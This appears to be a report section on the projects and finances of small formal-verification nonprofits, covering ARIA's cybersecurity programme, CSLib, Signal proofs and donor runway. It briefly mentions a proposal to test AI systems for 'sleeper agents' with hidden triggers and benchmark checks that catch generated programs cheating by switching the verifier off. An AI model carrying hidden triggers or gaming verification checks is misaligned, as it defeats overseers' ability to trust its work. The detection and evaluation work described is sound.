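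The red team has watched the work for six weeks and looks for what the proof leaves out. It might find a server that was offline when the administrator revoked the laptop and still accepts the laptop. The proof would still be valid, because it covers what the control plane computes, not what every server has received. Or the red team might fool the identity system into approving a new device. ARIA's example treats that system as trusted, so the proof does not cover it. In the last week, the blue team could decide to include offline servers in its next specification.

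A week is short compared with the six weeks that the HACMS testers had for each attempt, although they did not have today's AI tools. ARIA budgeted £2m to £3m for a red team to deal with three to five blue teams at once. Allowing for breaks, about seven sprints fit between September 2026 and November 2027. With five blue teams, that makes 35 attacks at £57,000 to £86,000 each. If all eight funded projects are blue teams, the same budget has to cover 56 attacks at £36,000 to £54,000 each. Unless ARIA has raised the budget, a week without a break-in will be much weaker evidence than the HACMS result.

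### What an award means for two to five people

ARIA expected a typical blue team to have two to four people, so a small nonprofit would be large enough. The awards are generous for a team of that size. ARIA estimated that teams would spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing, or £1.4m over seven sprints, which is about half of an average award. The remaining £1.35m would pay four people for 15 months at £22,500 each per month, including overheads. An average award is also worth more than Atlas's largest grant, the $2,776,000 it received from SFF in 2026.

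But much of what the small nonprofits do would not qualify. ARIA ruled out projects that only make tools, because the main result had to be a secure component. That would exclude a tool like Atlas's specification tool on its own, even though ARIA's call cites *A Toolchain for AI-Assisted Code Specification, Synthesis and Verification*, an Atlas report by Lin, Miyazono and Windham, as evidence that AI is making verification cheaper. Applicants also had to show that people would use the finished component, and ARIA looked for experience of delivering substantial systems. A group strong in specifications but not in security engineering would need a partner, and ARIA set up a service to help applicants find one.

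As with the tooling contracts, most of the work normally has to be done in the UK. Foreign organisations can sometimes get round this by setting up a British subsidiary. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA awarded £10.9m to the American venture capital firm Pillar VC a day after the firm set up a UK subsidiary. Another American-owned company, Normal Computing, created its British arm three weeks before its £6m award began. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams and that its contracts with foreign organisations ensure that Britain benefits. After this criticism, ARIA may be less willing to accept newly created subsidiaries.

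An award would also leave a small organisation little time for other projects or fundraising, because its team of three would be working in eight-week cycles and agreeing on a new target for each. If one person left, the team would lose a third of its staff, and a replacement might need a full cycle to learn the code and proofs.

Applicants also face an uncertain wait. In May 2026 ARIA said it would review later applications roughly once a month, but by December it was reviewing them quarterly. It warned that it might make no awards in a given quarter, and that it could pause the call or close it early. In the first round, work was due to start two months after the application deadline. A group that misses a quarterly deadline by a day could therefore wait about five months to begin, and a group with only enough money for four months would run out first.

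Late starters get less time, too, because every project has to end by 30 November 2027. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gave 31 October 2026 as the second deadline. A team that applied then and waited two months for a decision would have 11 months left. If the next deadline were at the end of January, a team with the same wait would have eight. The original call was for projects of 10 to 15 months. Two or three people will find it hard to spend the advertised £2.5m to £3.5m well in eight months, so new applicants will probably get a smaller award or have to rush.

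The Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute may suit many groups of this size better. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it had £27m in February 2026, with 60 projects in eight countries in its first round and a second round due that summer. The average grant was at most £450,000, about a sixth of a cybersecurity award. That would support two or three people for a year or more, and they would not have to produce industrial software. However, the project funds research on making AI systems act as intended, so a verified login server would not fit well.

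### After November 2027

The nonprofit had two other jobs in the original plan. As the main user of the tooling teams' software, it was to approve the requirements in May 2026. It was then to take over maintenance of the code in August or September 2027. ARIA could replace it as a user, because the cybersecurity teams and AI companies can also try out the toolkit and report what it lacks. Replacing it as maintainer is harder, because a maintainer has to keep working after the grants stop.

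One of the programme's unsolved problems that Ammann listed in May 2026 was how to provide maintenance, documentation, standards and governance for an open-source toolkit once ARIA's money ends. The job would suit a small nonprofit because it needs a few committed specialists and has no obvious customers. The lack of customers also means the nonprofit would probably depend on donors.

The blue teams will have a similar problem with their components. They own the software they write and can sell it, but they must publish the specifications and proofs. If they haven't taken steps to sell or deploy a component within 12 months of finishing it, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require them to release the code. A nonprofit might be happy to release its code, but someone still has to update it, and even a small change to verified code can break its proofs. A team that has lost its staff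 by 2028 can't do that work.

All the teams will also need new money at the same time, since their projects end together. ARIA said it might give extra funding to teams whose software was ready for wide use, and Ammann left open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. Under the current end date, though, a call that year could fund only short projects.

Other public funding is growing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government planned an extra £120m for the AI Security Institute and investment in AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Two days earlier, governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The announcement shows strong demand for better security, but the tools it describes find flaws in existing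 software, and none of the measures in the report funds proofs that new software is free of flaws.

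## Verified code libraries and a new plan at Atlas Computing, 2025 to 2026

Verified software needs maintenance after a grant ends, and that work is easier to share when many programs rely on the same verified parts. In 2025 and 2026 the small nonprofits took part in several projects to build such parts. Alexandre Rademaker, a researcher at Atlas, helped to lead CSLib, a library of computer science in Lean, and began moving the proofs for an Amazon arithmetic library into Lean. The Beneficial AI Foundation set out to verify the cryptography behind the Signal messaging app. Meanwhile, Atlas was turning from formal methods to a broader plan for starting new organisations.

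### What CSLib contains

CSLib is modeled on Mathlib, a library of mathematics in Lean. Many mathematicians contribute to Mathlib, anyone can use its theorems in new proofs, and AI developers have trained theorem-proving systems on it. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *CSLib*, the project's white paper, that computer science had no equivalent. They want developers to be able to build reliable systems largely from parts that others have verified.

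CSLib's steering committee comes from Amazon, Google DeepMind, the Lean FRO and several universities. In *Call for Technical Lead Nominations*, Chaudhuri (2025) asked academic labs and nonprofits to host two technical leads for a year or two, and expected companies to sponsor the posts. Rademaker, who was already working part-time on Atlas's specification tool, became one of the leads. CSLib (2026) announced its official launch on 20 February 2026.

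By then the library had definitions of how programs run, several kinds of abstract machine, ways to prove that two programs are equivalent, and a few sorting and searching algorithms. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes the common definitions that contributors build on and the automation that speeds up their proofs.

The white paper's main example of an entry is merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first elements. One theorem states that the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input, the two conditions that a sorting specification needs. Another states that the number of comparisons needed to sort n elements is at most n times the base-2 logarithm of n, with the logarithm rounded up. For 1,000 numbers, the limit is 10,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair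 would take 499,500.

The second theorem depends on a count that the programmer keeps by marking each step that should add one to the total. If the programmer forgets to mark the comparisons, the total stays at zero and the theorem is still true, but it no longer limits how many comparisons the algorithm makes. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan heavier methods that model the machine's work explicitly. The counting method also can't prove that no faster algorithm exists.

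Contributors can use AI to write definitions and proofs, but people review everything before it enters the library. The white paper names five maintainers. If AI makes contributions much faster to produce, the project's speed will depend on how quickly people can review them.

### How a program becomes a proof

The other half of CSLib is for programs in ordinary languages such as Rust, C++ and Python. Software would translate each program into Boole, a simple language inside Lean that mixes code with specifications, and then turn the Boole program into statements to prove.

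Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that adds up numbers. The sum and a counter i both start at 0. While i is less than n, the loop adds i to the sum and raises i by one. For n = 4, it adds 0, 1, 2 and 3 and gets 6. The programmer wants to prove that the result is always n(n − 1)/2.

A loop can run any number of times, so the programmer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program returns to the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that i is at most n and the sum equals i(i − 1)/2. The software then generates four goals:

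1. The invariant is true at the start, when i and the sum are both 0.
2. Each pass keeps it true. If the sum is i(i − 1)/2, adding i gives i(i + 1)/2, which is the same formula for the next value of i.
3. When the loop stops, i equals n, because the loop stops only when i is at least n and the invariant says that it is at most n.
4. The final sum is therefore n(n − 1)/2.

The programmer must also require that n is not negative. If n were −3, the loop would never run and the sum would stay at 0, but the formula would give 6.

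A tool called Lean-SMT proves the four goals automatically. It sends each one to a solver, a program that settles logical formulas, and replays the solver's proof step by step in Lean. If a bug in the solver produced a bad proof, Lean would reject it.

The proof is valid, but the white paper's caption wrongly describes this program as adding up the first n positive integers. For n = 4, that sum is 10, and the program returns 6.

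Real software must also be translated into Boole correctly. Boole's integers have no upper limit, while many programs use 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. The sum in the example passes that limit once n reaches 92,683. A translator that ignored the difference would let someone prove the formula for a program that fails on large inputs. Barrett and colleagues therefore want to define each programming language in Lean and verify the translation too. In *CSLib*, a conference talk from May, Barrett (2026) still described the translations as trusted, meaning that the proof depends on them being correct. He listed larger programs and realistic languages among the next steps.

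In the same talk, Barrett presented VeriStruct, in which AI writes specifications and proofs for data structures in Rust. People supply the code and tests that include claims about the results, and the system keeps repairing its work until the verifier accepts it. The tests help catch loose specifications because the verifier uses only a function's specification when it checks a call to that function. For example, if a sorting function's specification requires only that the output be in order, the verifier can't prove a test's claim that sorting 3, 1, 3 gives three numbers. A specification can still be loose in ways the tests don't cover.

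Barrett called reasoning about code the "base camp" for the Everest of AI safety. He suggested that AI agents could attach proofs to the code they give one another, which is plausible and useful. He also suggested that the formal framework would bind even a superintelligent AI, but this is true only of the properties someone has specified.

### Does everyday software look like a syllabus?

Quinn Dougherty, who writes the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* and wants the field to succeed, doubted early in 2026 that CSLib was what it needed. He was not sure that real software draws much on undergraduate computer science. He argued that problems resembling academic puzzles are rare in most programming jobs, and that the usual task is more like building a web service that passes requests to a database.

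For example, a hotel owner might want a proof that only the guest who made a booking can cancel it through the hotel's booking service. That proof needs a precise account of how the service identifies guests, what the database does when two requests arrive together, and whether hotel staff can also cancel bookings, none of which theorems about merge sort provide.

CSLib addresses this with Boole, which Barrett and colleagues designed for everyday code. Boole would provide the tools for such a proof, but somebody would still have to write the rule about guests and staff. Dougherty's objection is stronger for now because of the timetable. The white paper schedules Boole versions of elementary algorithms for the end of 2026 and forecasts the first verified real-world system of substantial size only by the end of 2027.

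The objection is also weaker for the software these nonprofits most want to protect. Cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels and programs that read untrusted files use a lot of textbook material, and one verified component can serve millions of users, whereas a proof about a hotel's booking service helps only that hotel because the service has its own rules.

Dougherty's newsletter also highlighted *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which measures how well AI proves statements about code in existing projects. It has 500 proof tasks in Lean from 23 projects, including compilers, type systems and smart contracts. Most Lean tests use Mathlib, whose definitions appear many times in AI systems' training data. Each *VeriSoftBench* task comes with the project's own definitions and the other files it depends on.

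Suppose a compiler project defines a "safe state" in one file and proves in another that an optimisation preserves safe states. An AI is then asked for a proof about two optimisations in a row. The proof may take only two lines, but the AI has to find the earlier theorem and understand a definition that exists nowhere else. *VeriSoftBench* therefore tests models both with selected material and with the whole repository. Comparing the results separates the difficulty of finding the right theorem from the difficulty of using it. The benchmark also examines how a model's success relates to how heavily each task depends on the rest of its project.

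Dougherty's main conclusion was that the peculiarities of Mathlib shape too much of what people believe about AI and Lean. That is a reason not to assume that an AI system that wins mathematics contests can verify a company's code. It also supports building CSLib, since a library shared by many projects would give AI systems common definitions to learn. The 23 projects are more realistic than contest problems, but they are formal-methods projects written by people who intended to prove things. Ordinary software, such as a booking service, would be a different test.

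In the study behind the 82% result in Dafny that ARIA cited, success at the simpler task of proving existing programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. On VerifyThisBench, where a model has to write the specification, program and proof from a plain-language description, the best models of 2025 passed fewer than 4% of the tasks. Newer models would surely do better, but the difference between the two results fits the argument that specifications are becoming the bottleneck.

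### Moving Amazon's proofs into Lean

Rademaker's second project concerns arithmetic on numbers too big for a processor to handle in one piece. Cryptography routinely uses numbers of 78 digits or more, and a 64-bit processor works with about 19 digits at a time. A program has to split each number into parts and carry from one part to the next, as people do when they add on paper. A missed carry gives a wrong answer only for some inputs, so it is easy to overlook in testing.

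*s2n-bignum* is Amazon's collection of such routines, in machine code for the two main families of processor. Amazon had verified it before Rademaker began. *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* (Harrison, 2024) reports that every function has a mathematical proof and that Amazon includes the routines in its open-source cryptographic library. The code is also "constant-time", meaning its running time does not depend on secret data, so an attacker can't learn a key by timing it.

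Rademaker is moving the proofs for Amazon's library from HOL Light, an older proof assistant, to Lean. Miyazono described the project in February 2026 as formalizing the library, but Amazon's proofs were already formal.

Each specification in the *Bignum-Lean* project has three parts. The precondition describes the state of the processor before the program runs, the postcondition describes the result, and the frame lists everything the program may change. Without the frame, a program could add two numbers correctly, overwrite a key that another program had stored, and still meet its specification.

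The plan has twelve phases for ARM processors, numbered from 0. Rademaker had finished two of them by the end of May 2026.

| Phases | What the port should be able to verify | State at the end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A program of two instructions | Complete |
| 1 | A program split into steps, with a statement to prove between them | Complete |
| 2 to 4 | Programs that branch, use memory or repeat | Not complete |
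| 5 and 6 | Numbers that span several words; stored constants and calls to other routines | Not complete |
| 7 to 11 | Two versions of a program that should do the same thing | Not complete |

The phases follow Amazon's tutorials, so completing all twelve would establish the method without covering the whole library. The port could not yet verify programs that read from memory, where big numbers normally sit. At a pace of two phases in roughly four months, all twelve would take about two years, but this is a crude estimate because later phases look harder and AI systems are getting better at this kind of translation. After the twelve phases, Rademaker plans to repeat the tutorials for x86 processors.

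The port would mainly benefit Lean. It will not make Amazon's existing code much safer, because Amazon has already proved that code correct. Reservoir's listing for the *bignum* package shows that the port builds on both CSLib and Mathlib, so it puts CSLib to demanding use. If Rademaker finishes the port, someone proving an encryption program correct in Lean could rely on theorems about the underlying machine code.

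### The Beneficial AI Foundation and Signal

The Beneficial AI Foundation chose code that had no such proofs. Its first target is curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a public connection. Signal, the privacy network Tor and many other programs use the library.

The arithmetic works like the clock with 17 hours, but with 2²⁵⁵ − 19 hours, a 77-digit number. The program stores each value in five 64-bit words and normally fills only 51 bits of each, leaving 13 spare bits in which sums can build up before the program has to reduce them. This makes the code fast, but a specification must therefore state how large each word may be before and after every operation. A specification that gave only the mathematical answer would omit the condition that prevents overflow.

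The Beneficial AI Foundation has tried two ways of verifying the library. One uses Verus, which lets programmers write specifications and proofs beside the Rust code. The foundation says the project reruns its verification checks automatically as the code changes, which should reveal broken proofs early, though someone still has to repair them.

The other way, described in Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally verifying Dalek elliptic curve cryptography*, uses a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust code into Lean, where people write the specifications and proofs. Verus relies on a large automatic solver, whereas Lean's small checker examines every step of a proof. But the proofs are about the translated program, so anyone who relies on them has to trust Aeneas and the descriptions that people write for functions it doesn't translate.

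The Lean project covers a chosen subset of the functions. The Beneficial AI Foundation states on its project page that the project covers only the "64-bit serial" version of the code, so the proofs give no assurance for programs that use the library's parallel or 32-bit version. The foundation presents the work partly as an experiment in making verification faster and cheaper at scale.

By 2026 it was applying the same methods to more of Signal. Slides by Tegmark list work on libsignal, the app's main cryptographic library, and on two newer parts designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. PQXDH sets up the first secret key between two people, and SPQR keeps replacing keys as they talk. The slides also present VeriLib, a website that shows which functions depend on one another, along with their specifications and proofs. CSLib plans to connect its collection of verified code to VeriLib.

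The foundation also pays others to do this work. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* says the foundation's Signal Shot programme is funding a Lean proof of the Signal messaging stack, and that the company, which sells verification services, plans to take part. The foundation's own income is harder to trace than the income of Topos, ALTER or Atlas, because none of it has come through SFF.

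Its repository also hosts the benchmark that produced the 82% result in Dafny, so outsiders can extend it. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes 26 tasks that one contributor added in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. A model small enough to run on a desktop computer solved 25 of them. The contributor also added checks for programs that pass by cheating, for example by switching the verifier off. One check rejects any program that gives the verifier nothing to prove, a mistake the contributor had once made by accident.

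A proof of Signal's code would be valuable because a flaw could expose the messages of a very large number of people. Its connection with AI safety is indirect, since it would not control what an AI system does. It would protect people against attackers who use AI to find flaws, and it would show whether verification can keep up with software in everyday use.

### Meetings on formal methods and AI

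Verification specialists noticed the new interest in their work. Barrett recalled that at a workshop at Google in June 2023, people worried that generative AI would find security flaws. He told them that formal verification was a solution, and they went silent. At a summit on guaranteed safe AI in San Francisco in March 2025, almost every talk mentioned formal methods.

Atlas tried to bring experts in formal methods and machine learning together at FMxAI 2025. Miyazono had hoped to hold such a conference in 2024. In November 2025, he told supporters that 70% of survey respondents would attend another event and highly recommend it to colleagues. That figure may overstate how well the meeting was received, because people who enjoyed a meeting are more likely to answer a survey about it.

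Atlas published highlights and lessons from the meeting. Miyazono doesn't attribute any new project, hire or grant to it in his letters, although such meetings often help in ways that are hard to trace. In his next letter, in February 2026, he listed events up to the end of March and did not include a second FMxAI.

### From tools to new organisations

In August 2025 Atlas Computing told supporters that it was "back, and better than ever" with a new strategy. It would list the most important neglected problems with powerful AI, along with possible solutions and the skills each solution would need, so that specialists could start work on them. A solution might be a company, a nonprofit, a policy or a project inside an AI laboratory.

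Miyazono became a research fellow at Convergent Research, the nonprofit that sets up focused research organisations. He said that his projects on formal verification and hardware governance (ways to control or check how AI chips are used) made more sense at the scale of such an organisation, and that many of them would now take place at Convergent Research. Atlas also received US tax-exempt status, so it no longer needed another charity to receive donations for it.

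Atlas hired Tzu Kit Chan as chief of staff, who helped form the new strategy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published Miyazono's proposal for testing whether AI systems contain "sleeper agents", hidden behaviours that a trigger can set off.

By February 2026 Miyazono planned to use the list by hiring a few "field strategists", whose work would fall between that of a think tank and a start-up incubator. They would start with a problem, design the solution most likely to work, and only then recruit people to carry it out. Atlas's starting list covered the security of AI models, cybersecurity and biosecurity, with about 20 challenges in cybersecurity alone.

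Miyazono argued that grantmakers often complain of too few organisations with the right skills and approach. Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs programmes for wealthy donors, has made a similar complaint about science funding in general. Both men lead organisations that offer to fix the shortage, so they have an interest in saying that it exists. Judging by their careers, though, few people in this field could have founded a group like Atlas or Topos, which gives the claim some independent support.

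The plan moved slowly at first. In November 2025 Miyazono hoped the strategists would start in December or January. In February he hoped for a start later that quarter, and he was still recruiting, raising money and showing funders a draft budget. SFF's 2026 grant eased the shortage of money. It went through Convergent Research, even though Atlas could by then receive donations itself. Because Miyazono works on formal verification at Convergent Research, it isn't clear from the route how the grant was divided between the strategists and verification.

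Atlas had also lost the people who did most of its formal methods work. Jason Gross left in early 2025 and reportedly went on to found a company, Theorem. CSLib's white paper of February 2026 still listed Rademaker under Atlas. By late April, he described himself as director of CSLib at Renaissance Philanthropy, with funding from Google and Amazon. Amazon also gave money to Atlas.

The move makes sense for the library, which is meant to last for decades and is safer at Renaissance Philanthropy than at a group of a few people whose grants vary from nothing to millions. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) reported raising $268 million for its own programmes and funds in two years. It also hosts the Mathlib Initiative, which shared a $10 million gift with the Lean FRO, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10m from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*. Atlas helped start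 CSLib, but it no longer employs the library's technical lead or receives the companies' sponsorship for his post.

Formal methods are therefore no longer central to Atlas. Verification could still address several items on its cybersecurity list, and Miyazono continues to work on it at Convergent Research, but the strategists could equally start a biosecurity group. The change also leaves a gap in work on specification. In late 2025, as the grant for Atlas's specification tool was running out, Dougherty wrote that somebody should fund an organisation to help people state and check what they want from software, and asked whether anyone was working on it.

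Losing Gross and Rademaker was a setback under the old plan, but Miyazono now wants roughly this kind of outcome, where a project starts with Atlas and moves to a larger organisation. Funders can judge the strategists by how many such projects they start and whether those projects survive, but that will take years. The money raised by the new organisations also won't pay Atlas's salaries.

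## How long the money lasts and what happens when it stops

A small nonprofit is fragile if an ordinary piece of bad luck, such as one donor losing interest or one engineer taking another job, could end its work. Four measures help to judge this:

- Runway is how many months the money will last.
- Concentration is the share of its income that comes from its largest donor or its few largest donors.
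- Renewal is whether funders who have paid once pay again, and how much.
- Dependence on key people is how much of the work would stop if one or two of them left.

A group can look secure by runway but not by donor concentration, or the reverse. One with three years of money from a single donor has a long runway but depends on that donor, while one with ten donors may have only two months of cash. Both kinds exist among these nonprofits, and Atlas has been both within a single year.

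### Atlas Computing's public account

Most small nonprofits publish their finances a year or more late, in a tax return. Atlas Computing's fiscal sponsor, Metagov, uses Open Collective, a website where anyone can see a group's income, spending and balance. By 23 April 2026, Atlas had raised $2,070,077 through its Open Collective account and spent $1,902,970, leaving $167,107.

| Contributor | Amount | First gift | Share of money raised |
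|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank Donor Advised Fund | $805,000 | April 2024 | 39% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $360,000 | March 2025 | 17% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 | February 2025 | 14% |
| Protocol Labs | $250,000 | May 2024 | 12% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $170,000 | July 2024 | 8% |
| Amazon | $75,000 | February 2026 | 4% |
| Good Forever Foundation | $40,000 | March 2025 | 2% |
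| Everyone else | $70,077 | various | 3% |

The five largest contributors supplied 91% of the money, which is unusual for Open Collective. Kimura, Nourry and Higo found in *An Analysis of Funding and Its Impact on Development Activities in Open Source Projects* that open-source projects on the site are funded by many small contributions. Atlas offered monthly subscriptions of $5 and $100, but nobody had taken one. Only two people appear among the leading donors under their own names: Jesse Han, who gave $15,000 in March 2026, and Atlas's own chief of staff, Tzu Kit Chan, who gave $1,316.

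Donor-advised funds and similar charities, which hide the individual donor, supplied about 65% of Atlas's income. The largest entry, the Silicon Valley Bank fund, was probably nearly all SFF money. Its first gift came in April 2024, and its total is only $10,000 more than the $795,000 that SFF's volunteers gave Atlas that year through Metagov. The donors behind the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable cannot be identified this way. If the same people were behind all three, a single source supplied almost two-thirds of Atlas's income.

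Amazon gave Atlas $75,000 in the month CSLib launched. Rademaker later moved to Renaissance Philanthropy, where Amazon helps pay for his post. If Amazon meant the gift to support his work, it has little reason to give Atlas more.

### Two months or eight

Atlas spent an average of $79,000 a month over the 24 months from April 2024. At that rate, $167,107 would last 2.1 months, until late June 2026.

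The same page also lists an "estimated annual budget" of $422,537, which measures income rather than planned spending. According to Open Collective's *Budgets*, the website adds up active subscriptions, one-time contributions from the past year and monthly subscriptions that lapsed during that year. An older Open Collective help page calls the result a projection. Because Atlas had no subscribers, the figure is roughly what donors gave in the previous 12 months. Treating it as a year's planned spending would mistakenly give $35,000 a month and a runway of 4.7 months.

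Dividing a balance by income gives perverse answers. A group with $100,000 in the bank that took in $200,000 last year would appear to have six months left. If donors had given it $400,000, the same balance would appear to last only three.

The income figure does put an upper limit on the runway, though. Atlas received $422,537 in the year from April 2025 and had $167,107 left at the end, so it spent $255,430 plus whatever it held at the start. That opening balance was presumably not negative, so Atlas spent at least $21,000 a month and had a runway of at most about eight months. If it started with $300,000, it spent about $46,000 a month and had 3.6 months left.

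The starting balance was probably well above zero, because the first money from Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation had arrived only a month or two before. Spending also seems to have slowed by 2026. The latest payments on the page were $11,000 and $4,000, with another $1,350 approved but unpaid. A reasonable estimate is that the money lasts three to five months. Some of it may already have been set aside, since the account includes a project to reimburse the costs of a second FMxAI meeting in June 2026.

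Donors gave about $1.65 million before late April 2025 and $423,000 in the year after it, a fall of about three-quarters. At least $300,000 of the later sum came from donors who had given before, though part of it may have been later instalments of earlier grants rather than new ones. In February 2026, Miyazono told supporters that Atlas was deep in fundraising and asked them to let him know of any open call it should apply to.

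### What the account leaves out

Some of Atlas's money does not pass through the Metagov account. Donors can now also give to Atlas directly, and SFF's 2026 grant of $2,776,000 went through Convergent Research. In early 2025 Atlas moved its project on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices that would let a chip prove how someone is using it, into a separate company called Earendil. Miyazono said SFF would fund the company and he would stay on as a senior adviser. In the Metagov account, Earendil appears only as a donor of $13,450.

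If all of SFF's 2026 grant is for Atlas's work, it would cover 35 months of spending at the old average, or about 17 months if the new field strategists double that spending. Some of the grant may be for Miyazono's verification projects at Convergent Research, which would shorten both estimates.

But the grant made Atlas's funding more concentrated. Adding it to the Metagov account brings the known total to $4.85 million, of which SFF's two grants make up about 74%. Atlas went from a few months of money and several donors to perhaps two years of money, mostly from one grantmaking process.

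Atlas also depends heavily on Miyazono, who writes the letters to supporters, raises the money and devised the new plan. The account lists two other team members, Chan and Rademaker, and by the date of the copy Rademaker had taken his new post. It isn't clear who would hire replacements for departing staff if Miyazono left.

### Topos and its three kinds of funder

Topos Institute is the only one of these nonprofits with recent audited accounts. According to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, it took in $2,717,916 in the year to 30 September 2025 and spent $2,456,173, or about $205,000 a month. It held $1,010,034 in cash and certificates of deposit (fixed-term bank savings). With no new income, that would cover 4.9 months of spending at the same rate, or 6.8 months counting the $384,688 that funders already owed it.

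The auditors also reported $2,364,354 in conditional grants and contracts due over the next two years, up from $715,379 a year earlier. Spread evenly, this money would cover nearly half of Topos's monthly spending. Much of it reimburses costs, so Topos pays its researchers first and then bills the government. If every government funder paid two months late, Topos would have to cover $294,000 itself, about 29% of its cash and deposits. A group with Atlas's balance could not finance contracts of that size.

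The Topos Institute's reserves have not kept up with its growth. Based on the tax returns in ProPublica's *Topos Institute*, its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) covered 8.0 months of spending in 2022, 7.2 in 2023 and 6.0 in 2024. The audited accounts give 5.9 months for 2025. Spending more than doubled in those three years.

Topos depends less on a single source of money. US federal agencies supplied 53% of its income in 2024 and 34% in 2025, though their support fell by only about 5% in dollars. The share dropped mainly because other governments, which had paid almost nothing the year before, supplied about $841,000. Most of that is probably British, since contracts with Topos Research UK account for $582,279 of it. UK agencies owed the group about $192,000, half of everything funders owed it, but funders owed the British organisation only $99,254 in all, so UK agencies also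 owed money directly to the Californian institute. ARIA is the only British funder of Topos known by name, so its theory contract may be worth much more than the smaller Oxford awards suggested.

Private donors, including SFF, supplied the remaining third or so. Topos has relied on a single gift before. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, records a $1 million grant from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give. If Topos received it all in one year, the grant made up more than half of that year's income.

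These three kinds of income give Topos time to adjust. The table assumes that one kind stops suddenly, the rest continues as in 2025, and Topos does not cut spending.

| Income that stops | Lost each year | Annual shortfall | Cash and deposits last |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | $924,000 | $662,000 | 18 months |
| Other governments, mostly British | $841,000 | $580,000 | 21 months |
| All private donors | $916,000 | $654,000 | 19 months |
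| All governments | $1,765,000 | $1,504,000 | 8 months |

After the loss of any single funder, the money would run out three or four months sooner than these estimates, because donors had restricted $188,283 to particular programmes. When a contract ends, some costs end too, which would make the money last longer, though usually because someone loses a job. Still, because Topos has several funders, five months of cash would give it over a year to replace its largest one.

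The British organisation is far weaker on its own. It spent about $53,000 a month and had $80,533 in cash, enough for six or seven weeks. Government contracts made up 77% of its income, and its parent supplied another 13%. Topos calls the two organisations legally independent, and the auditors call the British one a wholly owned subsidiary. Both can be true because a subsidiary is a separate legal entity. The parent can choose to rescue it but has no automatic duty to. Newer figures for the subsidiary will take a while because a new charity need not report until ten months after its first financial period, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history TOPOS RESEARCH UK*.

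Topos also depends less on one or two people. In 2024 its executives, including the chief executive, Brendan Fong, and his co-founder, David Spivak, received about 31% of all pay. Most of the rest went to other staff. Losing Fong would hurt, but several researchers could continue their own projects.

### The Beneficial AI Foundation and ALTER

The Beneficial AI Foundation received $1,865,000 in 2023 and $125,000 in 2024, a fall of 93%, according to Grantable's *Beneficial Ai Foundation*, which draws on tax filings. Its spending rose slightly, from $644,009 to $670,550, and its assets fell from $1,230,297 to $720,808. At the 2024 rate of spending and with no new income, those assets would have lasted 13 months, until about the end of January 2026.

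The foundation could have made its money last much longer, because over half of its spending went to other organisations. It made two grants totalling $360,000 in 2024, and GrantExec's *Beneficial Ai Foundation* lists two worth $394,185 in 2023. Its other costs in 2024 were about $26,000 a month, and at that rate its money would last 28 months. Cause IQ listed no full-time employees in 2024, so the foundation has few salaries to protect, and a shortage of money would first affect the people it funds elsewhere. It was paying for verification work on Signal in 2026, so it has probably received new money since the last of these filings.

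ALTER is Israeli and does not file the returns that US nonprofits must publish, so its runway is unknown. EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists $423,000 from SFF, $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants and over $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. SFF later granted another $40,000 and $60,000. SFF and Lightspeed, Tallinn's two channels, account for about 85% of the donations on record. Including ARIA's contract, whose value is not public, would lower that share.

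The Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave ALTER $320,000. FTX collapsed in 2022, and ALTER has returned most of the money. An organisation usually keeps what it has already received when a donor withdraws, and a runway calculation doesn't allow for returning it. Any runway ALTER had calculated from its bank balance would have been too long by the number of months the returned money would have covered.

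Two of ALTER's largest funding sources were also tied to one researcher, Vanessa Kosoy. Lightspeed's $316,900 was for learning-theoretic AI research, the field of her agenda, and she led the ARIA project. Funders were paying for her research at least as much as for ALTER, so if she moved to another institution, future money for that research would probably go there.

### Forty-five years of contracts at the Kestrel Institute

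The Kestrel Institute in Palo Alto, a formal-methods nonprofit that grew out of Stanford University in 1981, has survived by other means. It writes software that comes with proofs, verifies existing code and proves that changes to a program introduce no errors. Its flyer, *Your DARPA-Ready Formal Methods Partner*, lists 14 DARPA programmes it has worked on, including HACMS, which hardened the quadcopter. Its partners include universities, Boeing, Raytheon BBN and about a dozen other contractors.

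All of those contracts were temporary. Kestrel has lasted because it could win new ones, and overlapping contracts make it easier to last. If each contract has a one-in-three chance of ending in a given year with nothing to replace it, a group with one contract has a one-in-three chance of losing all its contracts that year, while a group with four unrelated contracts has a one-in-81 chance.

A deep cut in federal research spending would hit most of Kestrel's contracts at once, however. The flyer names ten sponsors, of which eight are parts of the US government, one is a laboratory the government owns, and one is the Ethereum Foundation. Kestrel's funding may be as concentrated as Atlas's by the donor-share measure, but it comes through many offices and programme managers who make separate decisions. Atlas depended on a few SFF volunteers in 2024 and on one funding round in 2026.

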